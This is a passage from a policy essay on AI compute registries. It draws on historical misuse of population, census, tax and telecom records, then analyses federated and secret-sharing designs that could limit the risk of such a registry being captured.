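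J. L. Lentz, Methorst's co-author, was running the register when the Germans arrived, and he stayed in his post. In January 1941 the occupation government ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register, and 160,820 people did. Clerks copied the details onto the cards in the population register and sent the forms to Lentz's inspectorate in The Hague. There, 25 typists helped produce two copies of a card catalogue of Jews, one of them for the German agency that chose people for deportation. From April 1941 every Dutch person aged 15 or over also had to have an identity card designed by Lentz. According to Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory*, the card carried a photograph, a fingerprint and a unique number, and officials later stamped a large J on the cards of Jews.

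The catalogue took several months, which was too slow for the German security police, so they told the municipalities, province by province, to hand over their own lists of Jewish residents. Still, the catalogue took far less time than the underlying register, which had taken the Dutch years to build. Deportations to the death camps began in July 1942.

Of the 140,000 people in the Netherlands whom the Nazis classed as Jews, 27 per cent survived, compared with 60 per cent in Belgium and 75 per cent in France. Seltzer and Anderson attribute an important part of the difference to the register. They note that Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and think the best explanation is that the refugees avoided registration.

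*The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) is the most careful challenge to this view. Croes and Peter Tammes matched wartime registration lists against the names of the dead for 306 municipalities. They found that 52 per cent of Jews survived in Enschede and only 12 per cent in Winschoten, although the authorities had registered people in the same way in both towns. Croes also reports that hardly anyone is known to have refused to register, and that German Jews were no more likely to survive than Dutch Jews nationally, though Jews of other nationalities were. He concludes that registration could at most make persecution easier and did not mean that the people registered would inevitably die.

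The register was the same in every Dutch town, so it can't explain why the towns differed, but it may have raised the number of deaths in all of them. Historians would have to compare countries to measure its effect, which is hard because the Netherlands also differed from Belgium and France in having a civilian administration dominated by the SS, few forests to hide in and no friendly border. The register helped the persecutors, but it is not known how many deaths it accounts for.

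The Dutch population register was useful to the German occupiers because it covered everyone, gave current addresses, and recorded religion. The Dutch removed the question about religion soon after the war. A compute registry would have the coverage and the addresses, but no field that identifies a group of people to persecute. An occupying army would use it to find machines. With a Level 2 register, the army would know from the first day which buildings to seize, and Lentz's example suggests that the staff who kept the register up to date might go on doing so for the occupiers.

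### Lawful widening: the census of 1940

A registry's purpose can change even when the government that built it stays in power. The 1940 US census recorded each resident's race under a legal promise of confidentiality. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, and two days later the Census Bureau issued the first of several special releases on people of Japanese ancestry. In January 1942 it gave the military authorities on the West Coast counts of Japanese Americans by census tract, a district of a few thousand people. It also supplied maps showing how many lived on each city block, and sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help with the removals. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group, the removals affected 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them US citizens.

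None of those tables contained names. Seltzer and Anderson use the term "mesodata" for statistics about areas so small that officials can act on them in the field. If a map shows that eleven people of Japanese ancestry live on a particular block, an officer only has to knock on doors there to find them.

The bureau did later hand over names. The Second War Powers Act of March 1942 suspended census confidentiality. The bureau had helped lobby for it, according to later research by Seltzer and Anderson reported in the Los Angeles Times (2007). On 4 August 1943 the Treasury Secretary, whose department included the Secret Service, asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The bureau supplied them in seven days. The list contained 76 people, according to The New York Sun's *Census Bureau Aided Internment Of Japanese, Researchers Say*.

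The official reason for the request was weak. Seventeen months earlier, a man on a train to an internment camp had allegedly told another passenger that they should have the "guts" to kill President Roosevelt, and he had since been in hospital with schizophrenia. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reports that the speed of the reply suggested "a well-established path" to Seltzer. But the evidence for this is thin. The researchers found only five later requests, none concerning Japanese Americans, and could not establish whether the Secret Service had watched anyone on the list.

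For decades the US Census Bureau maintained that it had never released names. Proof that it had came from the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk, because the bureau had kept no record of the disclosure. The disclosure was legal, as Fordham University, where Seltzer worked, pointed out when it announced the finding.

Seltzer and Anderson judge that, in the twentieth-century cases they studied, bureaucratic opportunism and professional zeal drove the people responsible more than ideology, patriotism or fear did. Before Congress changed the law, the bureau's director had already said he was willing to let defence officials check confidential information on individuals. An ambitious official may offer such help before anyone asks if it takes only an afternoon.

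This was possible because the census's confidentiality lasted only as long as the law protecting it, and because figures for small areas were nearly as useful as names. Both would also be true of a compute registry. Small-area figures would reveal even more about chips than about people. If a registry published only the number of AI chips in each county, and a county had one large data centre, the county's total would be that data centre's chip count.

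### Lawful widening: tax and health records since 2025

The United States has similarly been widening the use of its tax records in peacetime. Officials under Nixon misused these records, and after the Watergate scandal Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing taxpayers' information with other agencies except under strict conditions. In 2025 the IRS made an agreement with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. ICE then asked the IRS for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people.

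The law requires such a request to include the taxpayer's address, and allows the information to go only to officers "personally and directly engaged" in a criminal investigation or proceeding. The IRS automated the check. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) explains that most matches depended on a name and a taxpayer number. The address field only had to contain a five- or nine-digit number that looked like a postcode. According to Thomson Reuters, a district court observed that ICE could have written "Don't Care 12345" and still received an address. The IRS released 47,289 addresses, 3.7 per cent of those requested, all to a single ICE employee.

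In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington found that the agreement probably complied with the law, and rejected the argument that Congress had never meant to allow requests on such a scale. But on 8 September the same court upheld an injunction against the procedure the IRS had used to carry out the agreement. The judges complained that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review" (quoted in Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*).

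The rulings are less protective than the headlines suggested. The government estimates that under 5 per cent of the addresses it released were sent in response to requests with potentially incomplete address information. If ICE had completed every field and named the investigator on each case, much of the same transfer might have been lawful. The first injunction also came in November 2025, after the government had released the addresses. Another court, in Massachusetts, later barred ICE from viewing or using them, and the government appealed against that order too.

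Health records had even weaker protection, because their protection came largely from policy. Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, has about 79 million members. The agency that runs it had long declined to share patient data with ICE, and ICE's own policy since at least 2013 had been not to use such data for immigration enforcement, according to a court ruling that MyAttorneyUSA (2026) summarises. The health agency began sharing the data in June 2025. Twenty states sued, and a judge in California blocked the transfer of their data that August, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump HHS Blocked From Providing Medicaid Data to ICE* (2025) reported.

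In December the same judge allowed some of the data to be shared with ICE. Axios' *Trump administration can share certain Medicaid information with ICE, judge rules* (2025) lists the permitted fields for people living in the country illegally, which include immigration status, address, telephone number and date of birth. The judge blocked wider sharing because the government had not made clear what else it would hand over, or why. Seven months later, court filings revealed that Medicaid officials had improperly shared data about millions of people with ICE, and that ICE had passed the data to the analytics company Palantir (Joffe-Block, 2026, *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*). Once data has been passed on in this way, finding every copy is much harder than ordering an agency to stop using it.

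The litigation has continued, with mixed results. In September 2026 the Californian judge ruled that ICE could not have the Medicaid data of immigrants with valid visas (Becker's Physician Leadership's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*). A judge in New York, meanwhile, declined to stop the health department from sharing aid recipients' details with other agencies, because the nonprofits suing had not shown irreparable harm (Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*).

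The tax transfer was so easy because both agencies' files identified each person by the same number, and because the system could answer a million queries in one batch. A compute registry would need a similar identifier and a similar system to catch a training run split between several clouds. The original Chip Security Act also had no rule on which other agencies could consult the Commerce Department's record, so two departments could decide access by agreement, as happened with the tax data.

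Compute proposals already show mild signs of function creep. The draft US rule on cloud customers began as a measure against foreign hackers and later came to include a duty to report AI training. Heim and colleagues suggest expanding the records further because significant risks may also come from domestic developers. This is a good reason, since a model built in the United States can be as dangerous as one built abroad. But while each step would be easy to defend on its own, together they would turn a registry meant to track foreign attackers into one that records domestic researchers.

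*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines Sfera, a facial recognition system that Moscow introduced as a convenient way to pay for the metro. By 2022 it had led to the detention of 141 residents over their part in protests. Shortly before public holidays, police also used it to arrest people who had protested in the past, although no new protest had taken place.

### Break-ins: Athens and Salt Typhoon

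Some people take over a registry without any authority. In the summer of 2004, around the time of the Athens Olympics, intruders planted software in Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges. The exchanges had lawful wiretapping functions, which copy a suspect's calls to the police. Vodafone had received these functions in a software upgrade from the manufacturer, Ericsson, but had not bought the companion program that manages warrants and logs every tap. According to a 2007 article in IEEE Spectrum by the computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, the intruders activated the tapping functions directly and sent copies of the calls to prepaid mobile phones.

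About a hundred people had their phones tapped, including the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and several senior ministers. The tapping continued until March 2005 and was discovered only because the intruders made a mistake in a software update that stopped some text messages from arriving. Engineers investigating the fault found the hidden program. Vodafone removed it at once, which warned the intruders and made them harder to trace. The Greek government told the public in February 2006. A regulator later fined Vodafone €76 million, but no court has established who was listening.

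A 1994 US law requires telephone companies to build their networks so that the authorities can tap them with a court order. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that hackers linked to the Chinese state had broken into several telecommunications companies. The hackers, a group Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and copied some information about court-ordered surveillance requests. By the end of the year the White House had counted nine affected companies. A White House official said that a single administrator's account at one of these companies had given access to more than 100,000 routers.

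The surveillance requests were valuable because a foreign intelligence service could learn from them which of its agents the FBI suspected. Salt Typhoon is weaker evidence than the Athens case that a wiretapping mandate invites intruders, though critics of government access often cite it as proof. The Athens intruders needed the tapping functions, whereas Salt Typhoon exploited ordinary network weaknesses and took most of its call records from ordinary systems. Still, the affair shows that a list compiled for investigators is worth stealing, and that powerful companies with experienced security teams could not keep it safe.

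A compute registry would share the weaknesses of both cases, to different degrees. It would be a single valuable store with administrators who could read all of it. If the chips also reported their own location, that would add a second point of attack. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Chip Security Act, points out that manufacturers would sell the same chips at home and in allied countries. A flaw in the location mechanism could therefore reveal where American and allied armed forces keep their computers. This warning is speculative because nobody has yet found such a flaw, but the Athens case shows that an access function can be dangerous even when its owner has never switched it on. Periodic on-site audits would avoid the problem.

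### Inspectors who also spied: Iraq in the 1990s

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM had few resources of its own, so member states lent it inspectors, equipment and intelligence. Iraq repeatedly deceived UNSCOM. From the mid-1990s, UNSCOM ran its own eavesdropping operation, with help from several governments, to find out how the Iraqis were hiding things.

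In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had gone much further. According to Barton Gellman of the Washington Post, it had been placing agents and equipment in the inspection teams for three years. UNSCOM watched some sites with remote cameras that sent pictures by radio. American technicians had hidden antennas in that equipment without the knowledge of UNSCOM's leaders, and these picked up Iraqi military communications unrelated to UNSCOM's work.

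The spying severely damaged verification. The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed it for four days, and Iraq did not admit any others until November 2002. The spying was only one reason for their absence, and Iraq had obstructed inspectors long before the spying was exposed. But the exposure confirmed the Iraqi government's accusations and made it harder for neutral states to support the inspectors. When the Security Council set up a successor body in December 1999, it specified that the staff should be UN employees, not people on loan from governments.

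UNSCOM was vulnerable to use for spying because it depended on one member state for its technology, and because equipment for monitoring weapons sites could also collect military secrets. A compute treaty would have trouble avoiding either problem. American companies design most of the advanced chips that inspectors would have to check, so American engineers would understand the monitoring equipment best. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would also rely on national intelligence agencies from the start.

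Information needed for inspections would also be harder to separate from information useful for spying. In Iraq, information about a missile factory could, at least in principle, be kept apart from information about the president's bodyguards. With computing infrastructure, an arms inspector and a spy would want the same data. Sastry and colleagues observe that such data can be used to estimate what different states' AI can do.

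### When the industry keeps the records

The regulator that runs a registry can also come under the influence of the companies it oversees. It depends on the industry for information and expertise, and its staff hope for jobs there, so after a while they see matters much as the industry does. This rarely involves a break-in or a change of law.

The Minerals Management Service, a US agency, collected royalties from oil companies and also inspected their offshore platforms, two jobs that could conflict. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that about a third of the staff in one royalty programme had accepted gifts from oil and gas companies between 2002 and 2006. A second report, in May 2010, covered an inspection office in Louisiana. A confidential source said that some inspectors had let company employees fill in inspection forms in pencil, then traced over the writing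 in ink. Investigators found forms with both pencil and ink on them but could not establish that anyone had falsified the results. The report concerned earlier years, but it came out a month after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people. The government broke up the agency after the explosion.

The record was weak here because the companies under inspection could write it. Nearly all of a compute registry's entries would come from chip designers, resellers and cloud providers, so it would have the same weakness unless somebody checked them independently. The regulator might also have to ask the industry what is technically possible. Both sides in the dispute over whether chip tracking is feasible have already relied on what the industry told them.

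Industry capture would usually leave a registry with too little information rather than make it oppressive, because companies want regulators to know less about them. However, a large cloud provider might welcome detailed reporting duties that its small competitors could not afford, and an official who planned to join a chip company would have good reason to remember what its rivals had bought. No case of this has yet been documented for compute, and industry capture lends little support to the argument that a registry would become an instrument of surveillance.

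### Registers that held

These cases were included because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often registries fail. Nearly every country takes a census, and Seltzer and Anderson list ten cases of misuse or attempted misuse of population data. Six of the ten are from the Holocaust, and for occupied France and Norway they describe officials proposing new systems that would have put people at further risk. Sania and colleagues' study is limited in a similar way, because they looked for the features that make AI systems useful for repression and left the features that prevent it to future research. One of their six systems was successfully restrained, though. Amsterdam tested an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud, found it biased against people of non-Western nationality, and dismantled it.

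International arms control provides the closest examples of registers that have mostly been used only for their original purpose. More than 180 states account for their nuclear material under agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, governments also declare thousands of ordinary industrial plants to an organisation in The Hague. Chemical companies worried beforehand that inspections would expose trade secrets. Almost thirty years later, there is no well-known case of a competitor or foreign government exploiting one of these declarations.

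That record is not perfect. In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian officers outside the chemical weapons organisation's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. Iran has repeatedly accused the nuclear agency of leaking information to its enemies, which the agency denies and nobody has independently confirmed. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites. An inspection body can lose access through suspicion alone, even if it guards its files well.

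Several things probably helped keep these registers to their original purpose. The declarations are narrow, each government files them for its own territory, and states can retaliate against abuse by withholding their own information. The plants also do not move, so the agencies do not need a continuous log. A Level 1 or Level 2 compute registry could copy most of these features, but a Level 4 registry would have to collect much more data, much more often, than either organisation has attempted.

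Domestic protections have also lasted for long periods. Congress restored census confidentiality in 1947, and no later release of names has come to light. In 2002 the Census Bureau did give the Department of Homeland Security neighbourhood figures on Arab Americans, but it says these were already public. The tax-secrecy law lasted almost fifty years before the agreement with ICE. Critics can object that even one failure in fifty years harms the people on the list at the time. That objection is sound for records that stay sensitive for a lifetime, but weaker for a list of chips, most of which will be scrapped long before fifty years have passed.

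The history is also biased in the opposite direction, because successful spying stays secret. A software error exposed the Athens intruders, and the proof about the 1943 list took more than sixty years to emerge from another department's files. If someone had copied the chemical industry's declarations and used them discreetly, the public record might look the same. The known failures exaggerate how often registries fail, but some apparent successes may be undetected failures, and there is no way to tell which error is larger.

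### People and machines

The worst cases all involved records of people, whereas a chip registry would record equipment. This difference is the best reason to doubt that the Dutch register is much of a guide to compute registries. Owners can sell chips, move them or switch them off, but the people on Lentz's cards could not change their ancestry.

Records of equipment can become records of people, however, as has happened with cars. For most of the twentieth century, the authorities could learn little from a register of number plates beyond who owned which car. Now cameras can read plates automatically. Sania and colleagues report that one American company, Flock Safety, has cameras in more than 6,000 cities, and that police can search the results to see where a car has been. Businesses and residents' associations own much of the data, and informal arrangements with them have given federal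 agencies a way around state restrictions. Officers have to log a reason for each search, but investigators found that many of the reasons were too vague to audit.

The plate register became a way to track people when cameras added a running log of times and places. Going from Level 1 to Level 3 of a compute registry is a similar step. The list of chips and owners resembles the old list of plates, while the records of cloud customers, with their login times and IP addresses, resemble the camera network. The Dutch and American population records are therefore a reasonable guide to the dangers of Levels 3 and 4. Iraq and the chemical weapons treaty are better guides to Levels 1 and 2, where the likely victims are states and companies and the likely culprits are foreign intelligence services.

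The victims would also differ in their ability to resist. A critic quoted in the Los Angeles Times in 2007 said that census data had tended to harm people "without the money and legal resources to defend themselves". The owner of 20,000 H100s has lawyers, lobbyists and probably political contacts, while a student who rents eight chips for an afternoon has none of these and may never learn that anyone has looked at the account.

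## Federation: dividing the registry among several holders

Federation is meant to prevent any one office from being able to open every cloud account in the world, which would make it easy to watch even a student who rents eight chips. Several bodies each hold part of the records and answer agreed queries, so anyone who captures one of them gets only its part.

Most designs for a compute registry are centralised, like the global one that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scheme in which owners would register their chips with a central regulator, and rates it as feasible in less than a year. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) also favour a single international registry, which would cover chip factories and data centres as well as chips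 so that inspectors could pick machines at random and check them for tampering.

A few compute proposals contain elements of federation. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could share information, while protecting privacy, to catch customers who split up a training run. They also suggest that an American provider could report on a customer in an allied country to that country's government rather than to the US government. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that providers use bills and usage logs to total each customer's computing, with a common platform linking the providers. But the providers would send these totals to BIS twice a year, so the totals would still be centralised there. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers a coalition of states that would share an authority for checking signed statements from hardware and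 accept each other's statements.

None of these is a full design for a divided registry. The working examples come from public administration, biology, health research and network security, and their designers did not have chips in mind.

To see how the borrowed designs would work for chips, suppose an inspector wants to know whether a company called Northgate used more than a million chip-hours last quarter. On the earlier assumptions, a million chip-hours is enough for 1.4 × 10^24 operations, which is above the limit in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. Northgate rented chip-hours from providers in three countries, with 400,000 from the first, 350,000 from the second and 450,000 from the third. No single amount would be enough for a prohibited run, but the total of 1.2 million would.

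### National registers with shared rules

In the simplest design, each country keeps a register of the chips and cloud customers on its own territory. All the registers use the same format, and the governments agree on which queries to answer. Estonian public bodies have worked in a similar way since 2001, through a system called X-Road. The tax office, the population register and the hospitals keep their own databases, and X-Road carries questions and answers between them. According to its architecture document, X-Road (2015), organisations exchange data directly, and the owner of the data controls who can use each service.

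If national compute registers used X-Road, the inspector's query would travel like this:

1. The inspector logs in to their own agency's computer system, which checks who they are and adds their identity to the request.
2. The agency's security server, a gateway between the agency and the network, signs and encrypts the request and sends it straight to the security server of a foreign register.
3. The foreign server checks the agency's certificate and looks up whether the register has allowed that agency to make this kind of query. Unless someone has granted permission, it refuses.
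4. The register sends back a signed answer, such as "400,000 chip-hours".
5. Both security servers store the question and the answer, and a time-stamping service certifies when the records existed.

The inspector repeats this with every other register that might have records on Northgate, then adds up the answers to find out how much Northgate rented and where. The holder of each register also learns that Northgate is under investigation. If one of the governments involved secretly owns Northgate, the inspector's questions will have alerted it.

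X-Road has a small centre. The security specification, X-Road (2019), describes a central server that lists the members, their security servers and the certification authorities that everyone trusts to vouch for identities. The server holds none of the members' data. Two countries can link their national systems, as Estonia and Finland have done, by installing a file in each that identifies the other as trusted. An operator can end the link by deleting the file. A country that stopped trusting a partner's compute register could cut it off in the same way, without asking anyone's permission.

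An intruder who broke into one national register would get that country's records. The intruder could also query the other registers in that country's name, but only within permissions that those registers had granted and could withdraw. The central server holds no data but is still a serious weak point, because whoever controlled it could block any member. They could also, in principle, add their own certification authority, have it issue a certificate in the name of a trusted agency, and query every register as that agency.

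The other weakness is that X-Road checks only which organisation is making a request and leaves that organisation to check which employee is making it. The operator of a foreign register would have to trust the agency that the request came from an inspector with a good reason, and not from a colleague who was curious or had been bribed.

### Query logs

X-Road addresses this problem mainly through its logs. By default, the security server saves each message in full, and the signatures and time stamps make it hard for either side to deny later what it asked or answered. The servers get a time stamp for new records once a minute. If this fails, they keep working for up to four hours by default and then stop passing messages, according to *How Is the Time-Stamping Service Used in X-Road* from the Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions (NIIS), which maintains the software. This means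 nobody can make queries for long without leaving dated evidence.

But these are settings that an administrator can change. The administrator can turn logging off altogether or have the software record only who contacted whom and when. NIIS's *Message Logging in X-Road 7* explains that nobody can later verify these limited records or use them as evidence. Even with full logging, the server by default deletes archived records from its database after thirty days, and the administrator is responsible for moving the archive files into long-term storage.

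Full logs create their own security risk because they contain a second copy of everything the registers have disclosed, in plain text unless the administrator turns on encryption. They also show who is investigating whom, which is the kind of information Salt Typhoon took from American telephone companies. A compute federation would need to encrypt its logs and guard them as carefully as the registers.

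A log also protects people only if someone reads it. Estonia has an online data tracker that lets residents see which agencies have looked at their records. The justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, said in November 2026 that it had helped expose several cases of misuse and a cyberattack, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). However, agencies join voluntarily, and after nine years the tracker covers only 22 databases. The government has approved a bill that would extend it to about 300, including those of the police and the security service.

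The agencies with the most intrusive powers have been slow to connect to the tracker. In October 2026 the justice ministry ordered that the police and the Internal Security Service be cut off from a system for requesting bank data because they had missed the deadline to connect (Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register* (2026)). The head of the security service replied that the law did not require it to use the tracker for security work (Daily Baltic's *Kapo seeks restored access to enforcement register* (2026)). Compute inspectors would probably ask for a similar exemption, and their request would have some merit, since a developer that could see inspectors' queries would know when to hide things. The expanded Estonian tracker would address this by notifying people only after an investigation had ended.

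In a compute federation, the register that answered a query, or an outside body, should review that query, because the agency that asked has little reason to look for its own mistakes. In November 2026, Estonia's data protection authority formally warned the police after an officer who was checking a gun licence obtained an ambulance crew's notes. The force's own review had missed this (Teige, 2026, *Watchdog Warns Police Over Patient Records*).

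### A thin central index

With dozens of national registers, an inspector would waste time asking countries that have no record of Northgate, and would reveal the investigation to all of them. A central index solves this by recording only where each record is. The inspector sends Northgate's identifier to the index, which returns three pointers, one for each country where Northgate has an account. The inspector then sends the query to those three registers, and each country decides under its own rules whether to answer. For chips, the index would match a serial number to a national register. If customs officers found an H100 in an unmarked crate, they could learn within minutes which country to ask about its owner.

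Biologists already use this arrangement on a large scale. ELIXIR, a European network for biological data, links 25 national and institutional nodes with about 240 research institutes. *A decentralized future for the open-science databases* (Sharma, Munteanu and colleagues, 2025) explains that each node keeps control of its own datasets, while a central registry and an index of descriptions help researchers find them. The nodes first had to agree on common standards. Elsewhere in biology, databases developed separately for different purposes, and many still can't work together.

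ELIXIR is a good model for finding records but not for protecting them, because most of its data is open. Scientists distribute data mainly to avoid losing it, often by copying it. The American, European and Japanese archives of genetic sequences exchange new data every day, so a fire or budget cut in one country would not destroy the collection. Copying a compute registry in this way would reduce the risk of losing it but make it easier to steal, because a thief could target the least secure of the three copies.

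An index also reveals more than its designers might intend. Anyone who counted the pointers to each country in a chip index could estimate every country's computing capacity. An index of cloud customers would show which companies rent computing power abroad, and where. The operator could disguise the entries with a hash, a function that turns an identifier into a code that nobody can directly reverse. But serial numbers and company numbers follow patterns, so an attacker could run every plausible number through the same function and compare the results with the index. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this unless someone steals the key.

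A registry could also borrow an idea from health researchers. In *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI*, Kassem, Cansiz and colleagues (2025) propose writing access rules as computer code. A person who wants data submits evidence, such as signatures from named officials, to a program called a policy engine. If the evidence satisfies the rule, the engine issues a permission, which a "guardian" program at the site checks before releasing anything. In a compute federation, the rule might require signed orders from two countries before anyone could ask about a named customer. The guardian doesn't need to understand the rule, only to recognise who issued the permission. Kassem and colleagues consider this an advantage, but for a registry it would be a risk. Whoever captured a shared policy engine could issue permissions that every country's guardian would accept, so each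 country would be safer running its own engine.

### Secret sharing

In both of these designs, each holder can read its own records. Secret sharing prevents this by splitting each piece of data into shares, so that a set number of holders must combine their shares to read it.

For example, suppose three holders keep the number 7 so that any two of them can recover it. The owner of the number picks a random slope, say 3, and draws a straight line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by 3 at each step. The holders receive the heights at steps one, two and three, which are 10, 13 and 16. A holder who knows only that the line has a height of 10 at step one can't tell where it started, since a line of any slope could pass through that point. Two holders can draw the line and follow it back to 7. If the owner instead uses a curve that takes three points to fix, it takes three holders to recover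 the number. Real systems use arithmetic in which numbers wrap round after a fixed maximum, so that one holder's number gives no hint of the original.

Holders can also calculate with numbers that none of them can read. In Northgate's case, the three providers (A, B and C) each split their figure into three random-looking shares, keep one and send one to each of the others. Sums roll over to zero at ten million, like the mileage counter in an old car, so 20,400,000 counts as 400,000.

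| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum of shares | After rollover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure | 6,210,000 | 8,450,000 | 5,740,000 | 20,400,000 | 400,000 |
| B's figure | 2,930,000 | 4,180,000 | 3,240,000 | 10,350,000 | 350,000 |
| C's figure | 9,070,000 | 1,640,000 | 9,740,000 | 20,450,000 | 450,000 |
| Subtotal after rollover | 8,210,000 | 4,270,000 | 8,720,000 | 21,200,000 | 1,200,000 |

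Each provider adds up the shares in its own column. If all three published their subtotals, anyone could add them to get the total, 1,200,000, although no provider had disclosed its own figure. But revealing the exact total would let A subtract its own 400,000 and learn that the other two had sold Northgate 800,000 chip-hours between them.

The providers can reveal less by keeping the subtotals secret too. A subtracts one million from its subtotal, which makes the hidden sum 200,000. If Northgate had used less than a million chip-hours, the sum would have wrapped around past zero to a number just below ten million. The providers therefore only need to find out whether the hidden sum is in the lower or upper half of the range. They can do this by exchanging more disguised numbers, in a procedure called secure multi-party computation. The inspector learns only that the total is over a million.

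Each provider can still infer something about the others' sales. Since A sold 400,000 chip-hours, it knows that B and C together sold more than 600,000. An inspector who could repeat the query with different thresholds could learn much more. They might try 1.1 million, then 1.3 million, and narrow down the total with each answer. About twenty answers are enough to find one number among a million. The providers would therefore have to agree in advance on one threshold and on how often anyone may ask.

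Such calculations used to be too slow for large databases, and the survey *Federated Analytics* (2023) still describes several systems as inefficient on large datasets. But it also reports that one system, Prism, compared sets of 20 million values in eight seconds, with data split among three servers. A few thousand sums each quarter would be a small task by comparison.

A harder problem is that errors go unnoticed when nobody can read the figures. If B reported 35,000 chip-hours when it meant 350,000, the answer would be "no", and A, C and the inspector would not notice the mistake. Auditors would still need to compare some of the providers' original figures with their bills. A single provider or chip owner that has all the relevant records can instead prove a fact about them on its own.

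### The common identifier

The sum also assumes that A, B and C know they are adding figures for the same customer. Northgate may have opened one account as Northgate Ltd, another through its German subsidiary and a third in its finance director's name. The providers need to file all three accounts under one identifier before they can calculate the sum. Avellar and Grunewald's audits also depend on this, since they would link each provider's records to a unique customer identifier.

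A common identifier is useful for surveillance even if the secret sharing works. Once every provider uses the same number for Northgate, anyone who obtains the customer files of two providers can match them in seconds, without access to the secret shares. If the number also appears in tax or bank records, they can match those too, as the IRS did for ICE with taxpayer numbers.

Some systems for joint calculation increase the risk of surveillance. According to *Federated Analytics*, one called Conclave has to show the column of identifiers, unencrypted, to a trusted third party before it can join two tables. A government that captured this third party would have a list of the customers, though it would not learn how much compute each had rented.

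Network security offers a partial solution. More than a hundred Canadian universities and research bodies look for attackers by checking which internet addresses have contacted several of them. They send their complete connection logs, in plain text, to a central organisation, which sees far more than it needs. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) presents a replacement based on secret sharing. In its simpler version, the institutions agree on a secret key, and each uses it to turn every address in its log into one point on a curve. The same address always produces the same curve, so if at least a set number of institutions have seen it, the central organisation has enough points to detect the match and tells those institutions. It learns nothing about which other addresses they have seen.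 In a test with 33 institutions, the largest of which had logged 144,045 addresses, the calculation took 170 seconds, compared with several days for the best earlier method.

Cloud providers could use the same method to find customers with accounts at several of them, without showing each other the rest of their lists. The method has limits, some of which Arpaci and colleagues acknowledge. Their security proof assumes that everyone follows the procedure. A dishonest participant could add a name to its own list to find out whether others had it. In the simpler version, a participant that gave the secret key to the central organisation would let it test any company name. A match would not be suspicious in itself, since plenty of ordinary businesses use three clouds, and the providers would still have to add up the customer's chip-hours.

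The method also still requires a shared identifier. It prevents providers from seeing each other's lists, but each provider has to file its customers under a number that the others use. Governments could limit the damage by issuing a number for compute alone, unrelated to the tax number, but someone would have to keep a table linking the two, which would be a valuable target. A simpler protection is to number only companies above a certain size. Many countries already publish company registration numbers, so using them here would expose little new information. A Level 1 registry largely avoids the problem because it identifies chips and does not need a number for every cloud customer.

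### What division does to the risk of capture

The earlier illustration gave a registry an invented 2 per cent chance of capture each year, or 33 per cent over twenty years. Suppose now, again purely for illustration, that five holders each have the same 2 per cent yearly chance, that capture is permanent, and that one holder's capture does not affect the others' risk. The "Independent risks" column shows the chance of each outcome within twenty years.

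| Outcome within 20 years | Independent risks | Half the risk shared | All the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture of a single registry that holds everything | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Capture of at least one of five holders | 87% | 70% | 33% |
| Capture of at least three of five | 21% | 22% | 33% |
| Capture of all five | 0.4% | 18% | 33% |

If five national registers each hold a fifth of the records, and each independently has a one-in-three chance of falling, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will fall. A register that falls loses only its own records, so federation is somewhat stronger than its weakest member, contrary to the usual objection. The expected loss is still a third of the records, the same as with a single registry. Division by itself therefore replaces a one-in-three chance of losing everything with an 87 per cent chance of losing something.

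That may be worthwhile if the parts are equal, but national registers would be very unequal. A few countries house most of the world's AI chips, and capturing the American register alone would expose a large share of the total. Dividing records by country also leaves people exposed to their own government, which is the one most likely to be interested in them.

With secret sharing, capturing one holder exposes nothing. The chance of a breach falls from 33 to 21 per cent if an intruder needs three of the five holders, and to 0.4 per cent if the intruder needs all five. The last figure comes from multiplying the five holders' 33 per cent risks together, which is only right if those risks are unrelated.

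The holders would not be independent. They would probably run the same software, so one flaw, or a malicious update from whoever signs the updates, could let an intruder into all five. Five allied governments might also change their policies together in a war. The column headed "Half the risk shared" shows the result if each year there is a 1 per cent chance of an event that captures all five holders at once, and a separate 1 per cent chance for each holder of being captured alone. The total risk to each holder is almost the same as before, but the chance of losing all five rises from 0.4 to 18 per cent, and it would equal the risk of losing a single holder if every risk were shared.

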